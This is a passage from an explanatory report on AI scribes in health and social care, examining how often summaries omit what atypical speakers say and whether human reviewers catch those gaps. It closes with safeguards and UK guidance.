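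With many groups, however, one will look bad by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, shows that the expected spread between the highest and lowest of six equal groups is 2.25 times the expected difference between two. An earlier draft of the paper had wrongly judged a spread across six groups against the variation between two runs. If a scribe's true omission rate were 20% for all six groups, and each group had 40 conversations like those in the example, the best and worst groups would still differ by almost 5 percentage points on average. The researchers could repeat the test with new speakers from the group that looked worst to see whether the result holds.

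Finally, a scribe can reduce its omissions by writing more, although van Linschoten and colleagues found in Dutch general practice that longer notes aren't necessarily more complete. A summary that reproduced the whole transcript would omit only what the transcript had missed, and one padded with guesses might include a few more facts by chance.

Researchers should therefore report each group's summary lengths and hallucination counts alongside its omission rate. In the parliamentary debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the differences between parties came mainly from omissions, not misrepresentations. An update to a scribe might produce the opposite pattern. If omissions for people with dementia fell from 25% to 20% but hallucinations rose from one per summary to four, the omission gap would narrow while their records became less trustworthy.

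## Whether the people who check summaries notice what is missing

AI scribe vendors and official guidance both rely on a person to correct the draft before it enters the record. The evidence on these reviewers is thin, but it suggests they miss a lot. If they reliably restored missing facts, it would matter much less that a scribe leaves out more of what some speakers say.

### Recognising an error and recalling a gap

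"Appetite good" reminds Margaret's nurse of what Ruth said about eating. Nothing in the draft reminds her of the bathroom floor, so she has to remember it unaided, perhaps after four more visits in which people talked about sleep and tablets. Psychologists call the first task recognition and the second recall, and recall is usually harder.

Reading a draft may make it harder for a nurse to remember what the draft leaves out. In experiments with word lists, people who are shown some of the words as a reminder often recall fewer of the others than people who are shown none. Remembering a home visit is a different task, so these experiments only give reason to suspect a similar effect. But a nurse checking a fluent draft only has to decide whether it looks right, while writing her own note would make her recall what happened. In the Austrian care home study, a care worker rated a report 4 out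 of 5 even though the model had written it without any transcript.

A nurse who checks a summary can't restore a remark that she has forgotten or never took in. A busy listener probably often misses the same remarks that a summariser drops.

Review could therefore widen the gap in omissions between typical and atypical speakers. In the previous section's invented example, the scribe omitted 13.6% of facts for typical speakers and 25.2% for atypical speakers, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. If reviewers restored 30% of the missing facts for each group, the gap would shrink to 8.1 points. If they restored 30% for typical speakers but only 10% for atypical speakers, it would grow to 13.2 points, even though both groups' records had improved.

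### A test with planted errors

In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

A wrong statement is easier to catch than an omission only if the reader already knows the truth. A physician who has not just spoken to the patient may have to look up a date or a dose to see that the draft has it wrong, so both kinds of error require an active search.

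The result may not hold for notes. A physician answering a message has the patient's words in writing next to the draft, which should make omissions easier to find than after a conversation. But a clinician who was at the visit remembers some of it and may spot a false statement at once. Reviewers of notes could therefore do better or worse than these physicians, and the difference between omissions and factual errors could be larger. The study also didn't test whether reviewers miss more when the patient is hard to understand.

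It does show that a clinician's approval is weak evidence that a draft is complete. If the scribe left out 12 facts over ten visits by Margaret's nurse, a reviewer who caught omissions at this rate would leave eight or nine of them out of the record.

### What clinicians say they correct

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews held in early 2026 with 30 clinicians at a Californian health system. All used the AI scribe Abridge, most for more than 50 visits. They corrected errors linked to accents, unclear audio and wrongly identified speakers. In one case, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy, and the scribe put the discussion in the note.

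Nine clinicians described adding details that the scribe had missed, including negative answers to screening questions, end-of-life care plans, and assessments of how well a person was coping day to day. Some also said that a draft might keep the first version of a patient's story unless somebody restated the correction. That would be a particular risk for people who often correct themselves.

More than half of the clinicians described routinely adjusting how certain the draft sounded, partly to reduce their legal liability. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". A psychiatric clinician found the drafts of assessments and plans "severely lacking", because the work involves inferring what patients mean from what they say.

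These interviews show which gaps clinicians notice, but not how many they miss. Many of the additions were things the clinicians had asked, explained or considered themselves, which are probably easier to remember than a patient's passing remark. Clinicians also have a reason to look for some of these details, since billing and legal protection depend on what the note contains.

British GPs vary in how often they correct an AI scribe's drafts. Of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their drafts, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. One GP commented that the scribe makes every consultation "look the same", so that reviewing the notes becomes less meaningful.

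When asked which consultations produced more errors, 31% of the GPs chose those with patients whose first language was not English, 21% chose speech impairment and 13% chose cognitive impairment. The 13% figure isn't good evidence that scribes serve people with dementia well, because some GPs may seldom use a scribe with such patients and others may not notice what the notes leave out.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

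The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, published its study of AI transcription in social work in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law, dates the interviews to between spring and autumn 2025. They covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Several accounts describe the interviewees as 39 social workers. But Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar for people working in children's care, that the 39 interviews were mostly with social workers and also included senior managers and experts from industry and universities.

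Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some said they had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer worked at weekends and another who said, "I can't imagine doing my job without it." Some thought the tools recorded things they would otherwise have forgotten. Social workers' own notes have gaps too, and Parker, an associate director at the institute, accepts that the AI versions may sometimes be as good or better.

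Social workers varied widely in how much they checked. Bruff described some who went through each document line by line and saved no time, and others who spent about two minutes reading quickly for glaring errors. None of them said that errors were getting into their own records, but several were worried about their colleagues' records, as one would expect if people can't see the errors they miss.

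Social workers mostly described errors that were visible on the page, such as wrong names, "gibberish" and a reference to suicidal thoughts that the person had never mentioned. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Christian campaigning charity CARE, states that such false warnings have appeared in official records. In the case that Bruff and the magazine describe, however, the social worker removed the warning before it entered the official record.

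One of Bruff's examples is closer to an omission. Some documents focused on the weather or pets when the social worker wanted them to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Social workers also found the writing too formal and "not as person-centred". One doubted that a transcript would be useful, because her conversations were casual and the important parts were "dotted around". Margaret's visit was also casual, with the important parts scattered through it.

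The study provides little independent evidence about accents or impaired speech. Bruff said the tools can perform worse for people with different accents, second-language speakers and people with speech impediments, but he attributed this to academic research, not to the interviews. Parker said social workers might find a slight but persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plain mistake. The same should be true of a slight tendency to omit more for some speakers, because a reviewer reads one summary at a time and the pattern would appear only across many.

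Councils mostly evaluated the tools by how much time they saved. Some examined quality in depth and involved people with experience of care, but others lacked the resources. One manager wanted to find out whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. If councils use the saved time this way, social workers will have more conversations to keep apart in memory and less time to check each summary. Parker argues that councils should protect some of the saved time for reviewing.

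### The person who knows what is missing

Margaret is the only person in the kitchen who knows that she spent the night on the bathroom floor. The nurse can check the summary only against her own memory of the visit, but Margaret can check it against what happened to her, so she might notice that the fall is missing even if she has forgotten what she told the nurse.

To do so, Margaret first needs access to the summary. Someone has to tell her it exists and give it to her soon, in a form she can use, such as in large print, in her first language or read aloud. An online record is little help if only Ruth knows the password, especially if Margaret has been hiding the fall from Ruth.

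A patient can notice that a summary omits her fall only if she can follow the summary, remembers the fall and realises that the summary should mention it. Dementia can interfere with each of these, though not necessarily every day. People with aphasia may notice the omission immediately but struggle to explain it. Someone who used an interpreter during the visit may need one again to read the note.

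Finally, the speaker needs enough confidence to contradict a professional. Margaret may fear that a recorded fall will lead to a care home, and a parent under investigation may not want to seem difficult. If the organisation has deleted the recording, the speaker's word may be the only evidence against the note. A diagnosis of dementia could make people less likely to believe the speaker. That is a good reason to let speakers add their own account, even when nobody can establish what they said.

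A relative or advocate can help check a summary. In England, councils must arrange an independent advocate for a care assessment if the person would have substantial difficulty taking part and has nobody suitable to support them. But a helper who wasn't told about a fall, for example, can't notice that the summary omits it, and a relative may prefer a summary without it.

The errors that have attracted attention so far are easier to challenge than omissions. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports findings from Healthwatch England, which represents people who use health and care services. A patient who reads that she has a disease she has never had will probably object, but she is less likely to object to a short, accurate summary that leaves something out.

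Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, describes a warning that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents, with significant risks for family justice. A parent might not see what a summary left out until the summary reaches court, months after the conversation.

People may also check less if they trust that a professional has already done it. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, asked English carers to judge different versions of a care assessment. Carers rated the process much lower when the description did not mention a social worker checking the AI summary. When it did, they rated the process higher than manual note-taking on transparency and on having enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy. The experiment measured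 how much carers value a check, but did not test whether the check finds anything.

### Safeguards

Reading the summary back to the person is the most direct way to use what they know. The nurse could say, "I've got that you're sleeping better and eating well. What have I missed about the nights?" This is better than "Is that right?", which Margaret could answer with a polite yes. Reading it back before the nurse leaves also avoids most of the problems with access, and it might help to do this briefly without Ruth there.

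Some of the Californian clinicians already recap the visit aloud, though mainly so that the scribe records it. Ten also put gestures into words, for example by naming the arm a patient points to. They believed these habits reduced editing, but the researchers did not compare notes made with and without them. A recap can include only what the clinician took in, so the clinician has to invite corrections. The researchers warn that speaking with the scribe in mind may introduce jargon that confuses patients, particularly those with limited English.

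As another easy precaution, the nurse could write down the main points before opening the draft. This suggestion is based on the argument about recall, not on a trial, and her notes would recover only what she had taken in.

Some products could link each sentence of the summary to the matching part of the recording. Reviewers could then quickly check a sentence that looked wrong, but the links wouldn't help them find a fact that the summary left out. Shading the parts of the transcript that the summary used might be more useful, because Margaret's remark would be left unshaded. But a summary properly leaves out most of a conversation, so the reviewer would still have to pick her remark out from the rest of the unshaded text. Both features require the recording or transcript to be kept until someone checks the summary.

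Warnings on low-confidence passages could help when speech recognition is unreliable for a slurred or quiet voice. They wouldn't help if the software detected no speech, or if it transcribed a sentence perfectly and the summariser dropped it. The warnings would probably appear most often for atypical speakers, where they are needed, but those speakers' notes would then take longest to check. Before relying on links or warnings, a buyer should ask for a test showing that reviewers who have the feature restore more missing facts than reviewers who don't.

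Managers' checks have a similar limit. In the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said that staff there must edit every AI note and that managers provide an extra quality check. A manager who wasn't at the visit and has only the note can see that it is impersonal or badly written, but can't tell that Margaret's fall is missing.

Organisations can monitor the results by speaker group, as the GP survey paper recommends. Comparing how much staff add to each group's drafts would be cheap but could mislead, because few additions might mean either that the drafts were complete or that staff hadn't noticed the gaps. Checking a sample against the recordings, as in the matched-speaker test, avoids this problem.

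The last safeguard is not to use an AI scribe at all. According to Bruff, some councils ban the tools from statutory work, and some police forces ban them from meetings with social workers and children. Social workers also avoided using the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because being recorded could distress those people. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* lists a lack of consensus on appropriate use as one of the study's main findings.

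The best evidence for a rule about when to switch off an AI scribe concerns noise. In the Veterans Health Administration's test, human notes scored more than twice as high as AI notes for the consultation with background noise. The evidence doesn't justify switching a scribe off for everyone with an accent or a diagnosis of dementia. They would then depend on notes from someone writing while they talk, which also have omissions. A more sensible rule would be to switch the scribe off based on how it handles the conversation, for example if its transcript of the first few minutes is missing much of what the person said.

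### What official guidance requires

British guidance gives much of the responsibility to the person who reviews the draft. NHS England expects users to check every note. For care providers, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) states that a member of staff must review any care plan written with AI "to make sure it's accurate". A reviewer could meet that requirement as worded without looking for omissions, and so approve a care plan for Margaret that did nothing to prevent another fall.

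In November 2026 the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the government's first guidance to cover both children's and adults' social care in England. The guidance is non-statutory and aimed mainly at local authorities. The accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), describes principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight.

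The same press release promotes a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut the average care assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30, and the time to write it up from four hours to 90 minutes. These figures don't measure what the assessments contained. The shorter conversations are a particular concern for someone like Margaret, who may take most of the first half hour to bring up the bathroom floor.

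McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) sent *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to Scotland's health boards and councils in August. The rules for health and social care also differ. Bruff said in February that health services' transcription tools were subject to medical device regulation, but Stanciuc reported in August that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. A buyer therefore can't assume that a regulator has tested a product for omissions.

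The CQC, which inspects care services in England, warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that AI mistakes can be hard to spot, sometimes until after someone has been harmed, and that staff may lack the training to check outputs. In the PSA's *Joint Statement of Intent* (September 2026), the bodies that regulate and register health and care professionals announced plans for shared principles on using AI. These could include asking professionals to check for missing facts as well as wrong ones, and to offer people like Margaret the chance to say what the summary left out.
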